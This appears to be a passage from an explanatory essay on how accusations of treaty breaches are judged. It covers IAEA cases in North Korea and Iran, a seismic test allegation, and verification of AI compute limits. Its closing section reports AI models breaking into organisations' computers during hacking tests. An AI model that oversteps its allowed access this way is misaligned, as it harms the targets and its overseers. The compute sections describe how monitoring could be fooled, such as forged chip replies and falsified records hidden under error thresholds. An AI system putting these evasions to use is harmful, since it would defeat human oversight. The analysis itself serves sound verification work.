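North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The following month, the country declared that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, taking about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Samples that inspectors took at the plant contradicted the declaration.

Part of the evidence came from dating the plutonium. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14 years. Extracting plutonium from fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several extractions between 1989 and 1991 instead of one. The plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors, so it probably came from another batch.

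These measurements showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. It could have been grams or enough for a bomb. The waste from the extractions would have helped to determine the amount. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have stored waste and then hidden it under earth and trees.

In February 1993 Blix, then the Director General, asked for a special inspection of both places. Safeguards agreements allow such inspections when information from the state and from routine visits is inadequate. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected that the Agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country.

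After looking at the photographs, the Board used paragraph 18 to declare access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance, concluded under paragraph 19 that the Agency couldn't verify that there had been no diversion, and reported the case to the Security Council.

The council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that made it impossible to reconstruct how the reactor had run, which removed another way to settle the question. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the test doesn't prove what happened before 1992, and nobody outside the country knows exactly how much plutonium it had then.

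### How much a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of diversion only to the extent that guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of guilty states and 20 percent of innocent ones would refuse a particular inspection. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and a refusal would raise the probability of diversion from 30 percent, for example, to 63 percent.

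A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of a violation when the state has good innocent reasons to refuse. Many governments would keep foreigners out of a missile base whatever was in it. Inspectors can test this explanation by offering to let the state cover secret equipment, or by offering to take samples only at agreed points. If the state still refuses, military secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation, and the refusal becomes stronger evidence of a violation.

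North Korea's refusal was strong evidence partly because the Agency had asked for a specific test at two specific places, and samples had already contradicted the state's account. Refusing an open-ended demand to search the whole country would have been much weaker evidence.

If the Board treats the refusal as a breach in its own right, it doesn't have to estimate any of these numbers. It can respond to the lack of access without claiming to know what the site contains. This distinction is easy to lose in public discussion, where "Iran violated its obligations" can sound like "Iran is building a bomb".

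### Iran's enriched particles

The IAEA began investigating Iran in 2002, after an exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran hadn't declared. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant, and at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran said it had never made any. It had delayed sampling at Kalaye for months while it renovated the building, which made its denial seem less credible.

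Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, so it had to abandon its earlier claim that it had developed the centrifuges without foreign help. To test the new account, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier. Pakistan, the home of the smuggling network that had sold Iran the parts, provided old centrifuge components in 2005. That September, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. Some of the contamination, particularly by low-enriched uranium, still had no settled explanation.

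The laboratories had detected real particles of highly enriched uranium, and Iran was probably right about where most of them came from. Anyone who had punished Iran in 2003 for making the uranium would have wrongly compared its workshops with ordinary buildings, which hardly ever contain such particles. A workshop full of second-hand Pakistani centrifuge parts very probably would contain them, even if no one had enriched uranium there. The likelihood ratio for Iran was therefore close to 1, meaning the particles were about as likely to be found whether or not it had made highly enriched uranium.

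The investigation nevertheless uncovered other breaches. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium gas, enriched small amounts of uranium with lasers and separated some plutonium. ElBaradei described these and other failures to report in November 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance because of them in September 2005, but did not refer the case to the Security Council until February 2006. By then ElBaradei had reported that Iran had taken corrective measures, so the finding was about what Iran had hidden in the past.

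A similar question came up at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, where Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 percent and inspectors found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent. The IAEA resolved its questions about the particles in 2023 without a finding against Iran, and added equipment to monitor enrichment levels.

### The finding of June 2025

From 2019, the IAEA also reported particles of processed uranium at three places that Iran had never declared. In 2023 it accepted a possible explanation for the particles at one of them. Iran said it had done all it could to find where the rest came from, and suggested sabotage. In 2024 Iran complained that the IAEA was using unreliable information and false documents from Israel.

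The IAEA's use of outside intelligence had worried some observers long before that. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph that supposedly came from Iranian bomb research, and physicists soon found a large numerical error in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that the Agency's credibility would suffer seriously unless it vetted such material rigorously. Iran's complaint applies less to the uranium particles, because inspectors collected those themselves. Documents may have told inspectors where to look, but forgery would not explain the uranium they found there.

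In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which Director General Rafael Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025. He told the Board in June that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer questions or given answers that weren't technically credible, and that it had tried to "sanitize" the sites. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance.

The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with the investigation, but not that it had diverted material or was building a weapon. Iran maintained that it had cooperated fully. The Board delayed its report to the Security Council, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany described as a final opportunity for Iran to cooperate. The finding fits Carlson's view that refusing to cooperate is enough for a finding.

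Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 21 June. Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the Israeli attacks began. They cancelled the visit, and a year later Grossi reported that the Agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

Iran's foreign ministry said that Grossi's statements had paved the way for the attack (Iran International, *Iran says Grossi’s remarks paved way for US-Israeli attack*, 2025). Grossi "vigorously" rejected the idea that an IAEA report had led to a war, and said that this one contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones (UNifeed, *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER*, 2025). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, which supports Grossi's denial. But the "final opportunity" lasted less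 than a day, and the attackers could cite the finding.

### Did software write the accusation?

Some critics say the 2025 accusation came from an AI system. A commentary published by the Ron Paul Institute, an American group that opposes military intervention, claimed that the finding was based on "Palantir's Mosaic platform". It described the platform as a $50 million AI system that searches satellite images, social media and personnel records to predict nuclear threats. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies.

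Palantir's software was only one part of MOSAIC, which the IAEA (2018) described as a €41 million project, with 150 in-house staff, to modernise the computer systems it uses for safeguards. BloombergQuint's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reported that a tool adapted from the company's predictive-policing software was central to the system's analysis. The tool turned databases into maps that helped inspectors see connections between people, places and materials.

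In October 2025, Grossi denied that the Agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said AI helps filter and order information but inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary of his remarks at the United Nations. Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025) quoted him that month as saying the Agency's reports reflect "technical facts, not political judgments".

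A denial from the head of the organisation is weak evidence, since he would probably deny it either way. The contents of the case against Iran are stronger evidence. The case rested on particles collected on cloth wipes, uranium accounts that Iran had corrected and then changed back, and questions that Iran hadn't answered to the Agency's satisfaction. None of these depends on a prediction from the Palantir tool or any other software.

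The tool could have influenced where inspectors looked. Searching many sites would be a serious problem if each had a fair chance of producing a false match, as in mass surveillance of innocent people. Processed uranium doesn't turn up by chance in many warehouses, so searching widely does little to weaken the samples as evidence. It would weaken the evidence more if the IAEA had drawn its conclusions from patterns of travel or purchases. The IAEA could help settle the argument by stating, for each conclusion, which evidence came from inspectors and which from software.

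### A refusal after the bombing

Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November (IAEA 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that month, after European governments brought back UN sanctions and the Board passed another resolution against it.

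The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and almost all inspections stopped. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting. They have not been able to verify Iran's most sensitive uranium since June 2025, although they should normally check such material every month. The IAEA puts that stock at 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60 percent. It would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

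Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether Iran may keep the inspectors out. Grossi says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances" (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, 2026). Iran replies that the agreement has no rules for wartime and that monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit.

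Carlson points to a provision of the model agreement that may help. It requires the state and the Agency to agree promptly on another way to do the inspectors' work if a site becomes too dangerous to visit. Nobody had used this provision by 2022. It would cover unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels, but it doesn't obviously address a government's fear that inspections will show its enemies where to strike next.

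That fear gives an innocent Iran a strong reason to refuse inspections. If 95 percent of guilty states and 80 percent of innocent ones would keep inspectors out after being bombed twice, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say no technical obstacle prevents access. They may be right that Iran is breaching its agreement, but the refusal is poor evidence about what Iran has done with the uranium.

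Of those four accusers, the United States bombed the sites it wants inspectors to visit, while Germany didn't. An accuser that helped destroy the means of checking a claim shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, goes further and says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). His argument is persuasive about June 2025, but less so about the unanswered questions from before the war or the undamaged sites that inspectors were visiting in November 2025.

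*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* argues that Iran's accusations against the Agency only heighten suspicion. But the accusations are weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent government in Iran's position would be at least as angry. The missing stockpile is a good reason to want inspectors back urgently, whatever Iran's motives, because a hidden bomb programme could do enormous harm. That urgency isn't evidence that such a programme exists.

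### A small tremor in China

Inspectors have never been able to check the American claim that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the accusation on 6 February 2026 at a disarmament conference in Geneva. China denied it and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). President Trump had announced the previous October that American testing would resume.

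The two tremors that the test-ban organisation recorded that day were far too small for its network to identify their cause. DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling them in large cavities. Liang cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

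The alleged explosion would therefore have produced only a tiny signal, as would a small earthquake. The size of the tremors can't distinguish between them, and the lack of a bigger signal doesn't clear China. The relative strength of different kinds of wave is more informative. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the compressional waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, were strong compared with the sideways shear waves. Explosions can produce that pattern, but it can also appear in earthquake data, especially when most of the data come from one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

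The United States may have other evidence that it hasn't published. In 2019 it said that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it didn't accuse China of a violation. Outsiders can judge only the seismic data, which aren't enough for a finding even on the balance of probabilities.

An on-site inspection could have added the missing corroboration. Under the test-ban treaty, any member could request one, and it would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council approved. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gas. But inspections are available only once the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including China's and the United States' (CTBTO (2026)).

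Even with the treaty in force, an inspection request in February 2026 would have come too late for some of the best evidence. An underground nuclear explosion creates argon-37, a radioactive gas that can seep to the surface and has few natural sources. Half of it decays every 35 days, so it would have halved almost sixty times between the tremors and the public accusation, leaving nothing to detect. Inspectors who knew where to drill might still have found a cavity or longer-lived traces underground.

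## Accusing a state or company of breaking limits on AI computing

A finished training run leaves less evidence than an underground explosion, which creates a cavity that inspectors can drill into. The trained model may fit on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who arrive a year later depend on any records made while the chips were running.

### The rules at the end of 2026

No international agreement in force limits AI training. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the invented case comes from a draft that no government has adopted. The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties if they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't forbid the training.

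The limits that a government actually enforces restrict who may buy or rent the chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, though *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it still allows some sales of the older H200 chip case by case. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Those that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get an American licence or risk losing future shipments (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

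The rule also requires a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, on the grounds that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This claim about base rates is a good reason to check buyers there more often, but it isn't evidence that any particular buyer has diverted a chip.

Congress may soon add to these rules. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, names three bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,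 backed the chip measures on 3 December. None of the three bills was law by 4 December.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An accusation could start from several kinds of evidence, all of which have innocent explanations:

| Source of the alarm | What it can show | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | A large building with heavy cooling | Cloud services, cryptocurrency mining |
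| Power use | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Weather simulations, inefficient engineers |
| Chip-location checks | The greatest distance a chip can be from a server | A slow network, a chip in storage or repair |
| Workload classification | That activity looks like training | Scientific work with a similar pattern |
| Network taps and re-computation | Whether the declared work produced the recorded output | A software fault, a wrong setting in the records |
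| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites, orders and motives | A misunderstanding, a grudge, hope of a reward |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images work best on big sites. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than a hospital might, so their heat would hardly stand out in a city. A hundred thousand draw about 140 megawatts, which takes a large substation and rows of cooling equipment. But even a perfect heat image can't show whether a site is training AI or doing some other computing.

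Workload classification tries to make that distinction without reading the owner's code. The *Summary* by MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI development, explains that large training runs need very fast links between chips. Inspectors can learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are harmless by studying samples of a data centre's ordinary work. But weather simulations also need fast links, so a traffic monitor may seem to confirm the electricity meter's alarm when both have mistaken a simulation for a training run. MIRI concedes that such indirect methods are hard to protect against an owner who is trying to fool them.

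A location check sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore that quickly, but a chip in China, some 2,000 kilometres away, could not, so a fast reply can clear an owner accused of having the chip there. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds proves very little, because it could have come from China or been delayed by a busy network.

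MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could forge a chip's reply to a timing check by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip. A small device in Singapore could then reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen, and only somebody who visited and counted the chips would notice. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, but a demonstration doesn't show how well the checks would resist forgery.

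A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia, which is why the November rule requires data centres to identify their end users.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no sensor would, such as an order to hide a training run, and they need no new technology. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who provide credible information about smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Rewards encourage honest witnesses to come forward but also give people a reason to exaggerate. A tip is most useful when inspectors can use it to decide which building to visit or which records to request.

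### Records that neither side can rewrite

An accusation is much easier to check if the owner committed to one version of events before being accused. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, describes a way to do this between rival states. Nobody has built the whole system.

First, inspectors install network taps on the cables that connect groups of perhaps a few hundred chips to the outside world. The taps copy the traffic and calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for each batch. Only the hashes leave the building. The owner keeps the data and a list describing each stretch of traffic, such as "reply to a customer". The owner also calculates the hashes independently to check that the taps send nothing else.

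Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The owner can't fabricate data then, because it wouldn't match the old hashes. The owner also couldn't have prepared only the records to be checked, because nobody knew which ones those would be.

The inspectors then rerun the work, ideally on computers that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small clusters that both sides guard. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chip, so he proposes a sealed room inside the data centre with at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded output. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

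The inspectors may still need fast commercial chips for the heavy calculations. They can use chips they don't trust by giving the chips the inputs but not the output the owner claimed, so that a rigged chip can't just repeat the owner's answer.

The third party and an owner who disputes the result can both rerun the same record. This is a big improvement on the Horizon trials, where the accused had to guess what was in records that only the accuser could see.

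A rerun of the work may not match the original even if the owner is honest. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To reproduce the work exactly, the owner has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. An error in any of these records can cause a mismatch, as can a cosmic ray that flips a bit of memory.

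Cankaya counts a missing record as an outright failure, because the owner had promised to keep the data. The data could still have been lost to a broken hard drive, so a careful owner would keep a second copy.

### How many mismatches justify an accusation

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s. The illegal run in the invented case, which took 1,000 chips thirty days, would use 1 percent of the centre's monthly capacity. The owner disguises it by falsifying 1 percent of the records. Suppose also that 0.1 percent of honest records fail a rerun, and that inspectors check 1,000 records a month.

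If the inspectors raise an alarm over a single mismatch, the chance that they accuse an honest owner is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

The same 63 percent appears in Cankaya's appendix as the chance that 1,000 checks will detect a flaw in 0.1 percent of records. Detection is useful if the flaws are cheating, but if they are rounding errors, 63 percent is the chance of a false alarm.

Inspectors can avoid most false alarms by waiting for more mismatches. If each of n records fails with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures is

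[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The probability of five or more mismatches is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for k = 0 to 4. About 1.1 percent of the cheat's records fail, because the falsified records add to the honest errors.

| Mismatches needed for an alarm | Honest owner accused | Cheat caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 86% |

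Five mismatches is a good threshold here. An alarm at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 270, compared with 1.6 for an alarm at one mismatch. If 1 owner in 1,000 cheats, an alarm at five mismatches raises the probability of cheating to 21 percent. In the earlier example of costs, that probability was high enough to justify a short pause but far too low to justify destroying the chips.

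The number of samples doesn't have to grow with the data centre, because a thousand records are as informative about 100,000 chips as about 1,000. But the same percentage of falsified records can hide more computing in a larger data centre. An operator who falsified only 0.2 percent of the records would be caught 18 percent of the time and could do about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP of secret training each month, enough to pass the limit within four months.

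The example assumes that the honest error rate is 0.1 percent. If a bad software update raised it to 0.5 percent, an honest owner would have a 56 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Errors may also come in clusters, for example when one faulty chip spoils thousands of neighbouring records. Inspectors should measure the honest rate on test jobs, and again after every update.

The 98.5 percent chance of catching a cheat also depends on every falsified record failing the rerun. If a cheat learned to make half of them pass, the chance would fall to about 71 percent. The sample covers only chips whose cables pass through a tap, so it provides no evidence about a second, undeclared data centre.

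If inspectors audit ten honest data centres every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 35 percent.

### The American blacklist

Export controls require much less evidence than this. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that can't receive American technology without a licence, which it usually refuses. Under the Export Administration Regulations, officials can list a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

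An Entity listing requires "specific and articulable facts," the phrase American courts use for reasonable suspicion, which is the standard for a brief police stop. But a listing has no end date, and it could ruin a company that rents out American chips. The argument for a low standard is that nobody can recall a smuggled chip, and that foreign companies have no right to buy American technology. That is persuasive for a temporary ban. A fairer rule would let the low standard justify a listing for, say, six months and require stronger evidence to renew it.

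Officials put a company on a separate Unverified List when, for reasons outside their control, they can't complete a check on how it uses American goods. Exporters can still sell to the company, but they lose the usual exemptions from licensing and must first get a signed statement from it. Officials remove the company from the list when they verify that it is a legitimate buyer.

The Unverified List resembles the nuclear inspectors' finding of "not able to verify", but has the advantage of mild and clear consequences. It also seems to get governments to allow checks. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, the department could put the company on the Unverified List, and if the check was still blocked after another 60 days, on the Entity List. That December it removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after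 China allowed the checks.

A company on the Entity List can ask for removal by writing to the End-User Review Committee, which consists of officials from several departments. The committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list. The regulations don't entitle the company to see the evidence against it. Going to court rarely helps, because the export-control statute exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a textile company accused of using forced labour, partly because the remaining grounds for review are so narrow.

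### Megaspeed and Apex

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes official documents, reports that the department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents working with Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

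The official reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. The department has not found that any chip reached an unauthorised user. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Singapore's government has been more specific about what it suspects. It told reporters that servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might then have been sent elsewhere, contrary to what the exporter had declared. If so, investigators still have to establish where the servers went, who sent them and whether that broke American law. Megaspeed's rental of chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies is a separate matter, because most of it happened before the November rule on remote access.

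The timing makes it harder to judge how strong the evidence is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not, according to AsiaOne. That same week, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head (he has since returned). The published timeline contains no discovery after June 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether new evidence or political pressure changed the department's mind.

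One of the six other companies was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied that Apex had diverted any restricted chips and promised to use "all legal avenues" to contest it (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). The main problem with listing companies for risk alone is that such a denial doesn't answer the accusation, because a company that has never diverted a chip may still pose a risk of doing so. Apex could offer to let inspectors count its chips and read its rental records, but the regulations don't say what result would be good enough.

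### A law that would track chips

A location check might have settled part of the Megaspeed dispute early by showing whether the servers were still in Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would make such evidence more common. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The options include inspections, company statements and location pings, and the department could choose just one.

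A company's own statement that it still has its chips is weak evidence, since a smuggler would sign it too. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to replace the missing ones, so inspectors would have to arrive unannounced or check the identity of each chip.

The bill would also require a report to the department whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip hasn't been diverted. This could produce many reports about chips that nobody diverted. If 0.1 percent of chips failed to respond in a month because they were broken or in storage, an owner of 100,000 chips would generate 100 reports. The department could handle these as it handles the Unverified List, by asking for proof of where the chips are and restricting new sales only if it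 receives none.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

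### A joint body and responses agreed in advance

A treaty between rivals couldn't work like the Entity List, where one side judges the other on secret evidence. Cankaya argues that the two sides must agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that reliably end with the problem attributed to either a technical fault or cheating. He doesn't specify the steps. The draft treaty in the invented case would have technical staff run the inspections and its Executive Council make the findings.

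From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint body for this kind of dispute, the Standing Consultative Commission. It met in private to discuss suspected breaches of arms treaties and cleared up a number of misunderstandings, but it couldn't force a state to admit a breach. In the 1980s the United States complained that a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, broke the treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government insisted the radar was for tracking satellites, and admitted the breach only in 1989.

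The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and set deadlines. If Iran and the inspectors couldn't agree on access to a suspicious site, an eight-member commission could decide by five votes, and the whole process was limited to 24 days. No single member, including Iran, had a veto. If there was a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. For computing, 24 days is too slow, because a thirty-day training run would be nearly finished by then.

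For the data centre with 100,000 chips, the two sides could agree on a rule like this one. If a month's sample contains fewer than five mismatches, the owner explains each one, and nobody announces anything. If it contains five or more, the inspectors immediately draw another 1,000 records. Random errors would make an honest owner fail both samples about once in 75,000 tries.

A lasting software fault could make an honest owner fail both samples, so the inspectors would next run their own test jobs on the owner's chips. If the test jobs fail about as often as the owner's records, the system is probably at fault. If every test job reruns correctly but the owner's records keep failing, the inspectors have reason to ask the owner for an explanation. They could then pause the affected group of a few hundred chips while both sides examine the failed records together.

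These steps should start automatically, because a council that includes the accused might never vote for them. Penalties should still need a decision by several governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement, so that nobody can abuse the monitoring system to shut down a rival's chips. The technical staff should report how many records failed and which explanations they have ruled out.

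### Whether honest errors give a cheat cover

If mismatches are common, a cheater can blame each one on a bug. Cankaya accepts that this weakens deterrence, and a calculation supports this view. Suppose the owner of the 100,000 chips falsifies only 0.1 percent of the records, which is also the rate of honest errors. The secret run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in the eighth month. With a threshold of five mismatches, the inspectors would have only a 35 percent chance of noticing by then.

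Pooling all eight months of records helps a little. With 8,000 records and a threshold of 17 mismatches, the false-alarm rate would still be about 0.4 percent, and the chance of catching the cheat would be 43 percent.

Reducing honest errors helps much more. If engineers traced the causes of mismatches and cut the rate of honest errors to 0.01 percent, the inspectors could use a threshold of five for the whole eight months. They would then catch the same cheat 94 percent of the time and accuse an honest owner only 0.1 percent of the time. Investigating mismatches is therefore worthwhile even when there are too few to trigger an alarm.

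A cheat might respond by creating faults on purpose. The agreement could set a maximum error rate and require an owner who exceeds it to accept more sampling until the rate falls. The inspectors wouldn't need to prove why the errors had increased.

### Whether inspections leak secrets

The taps send out only hashes, from which nobody can practically recover the data. The sealed room is a bigger risk, because the inspectors' computers there have to handle the owner's models and customer data. Cankaya wants the owner to see everything that leaves the room and resend it through the owner's equipment, which removes any signal hidden in the light or the timing. A rigged computer could still leak one bit of information by giving a wrong answer on purpose, so he proposes a limit on how many such faults either side will tolerate.

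Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner prove that a computation gave the recorded output without showing anyone the data. One system that Cankaya describes took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 proofs would take a hundred chips a little over two hours. Cankaya still treats the technique as a fallback, because the biggest models would take longer and current proofs don't reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

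Both methods give the accused a better chance to contest the accusation than the information barriers used on warheads, because the owner keeps the full record and can examine any mismatch. Other governments are worse off because they see only a verdict. The third party's cluster is partly meant to help them.

Monitoring technology isn't ready for an agreement between rivals. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get round monitoring by chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed this winter would have to rely mostly on site visits, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Evidence from these sources can justify an inspection much more easily than a penalty.

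### If a state refuses access

If inspectors counted only the sampled records that an owner handed over, a cheating owner could pass every audit by withholding the falsified ones. The agreement therefore has to count a withheld record as a mismatch, whatever reason the owner gives.

A state might also keep inspectors out of a data centre altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions two ways to treat this. The other parties could presume that the state is hiding a breach, or the agreement could make refusing access a breach in itself. The second is safer because, as with nuclear inspections, the other parties don't have to guess what the state is hiding.

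The response should be to withhold something from the state until it allows access. A country that buys its chips abroad could lose new shipments until it admits inspectors, as companies on the Unverified List lose their exemptions. It could also gain from admitting them, because sellers that can verify how their chips are used have less need to ban sales to whole countries. Withholding chips works much less well against a state that makes its own, as China increasingly does. The other parties would have to rely on satellites and informants, which may reveal a data centre with 100,000 chips but could easily miss one with 1,000.

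## Acting on an AI monitor's flag against another AI system

A company investigating one of its own AI models has access that inspectors outside a closed data centre lack. It keeps the logs, can question the model as often as it likes, and can recreate the situation to see whether the model does the same thing again. But it also built the model and sells it, so it isn't a neutral investigator.

The best-documented investigation of this kind began in July 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced that its models had broken into the computers of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and published a long analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The logs recorded the break-ins but did not show conclusively whether the models thought their targets were real.

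### Who the accused is

A flag on an AI model can have consequences for three parties. The model, whose actions are in the log, may be stopped, retrained or withdrawn, but it owns nothing and has no right of appeal. The developer may have to restrict a product, and the customer who was running the model may lose access to it.

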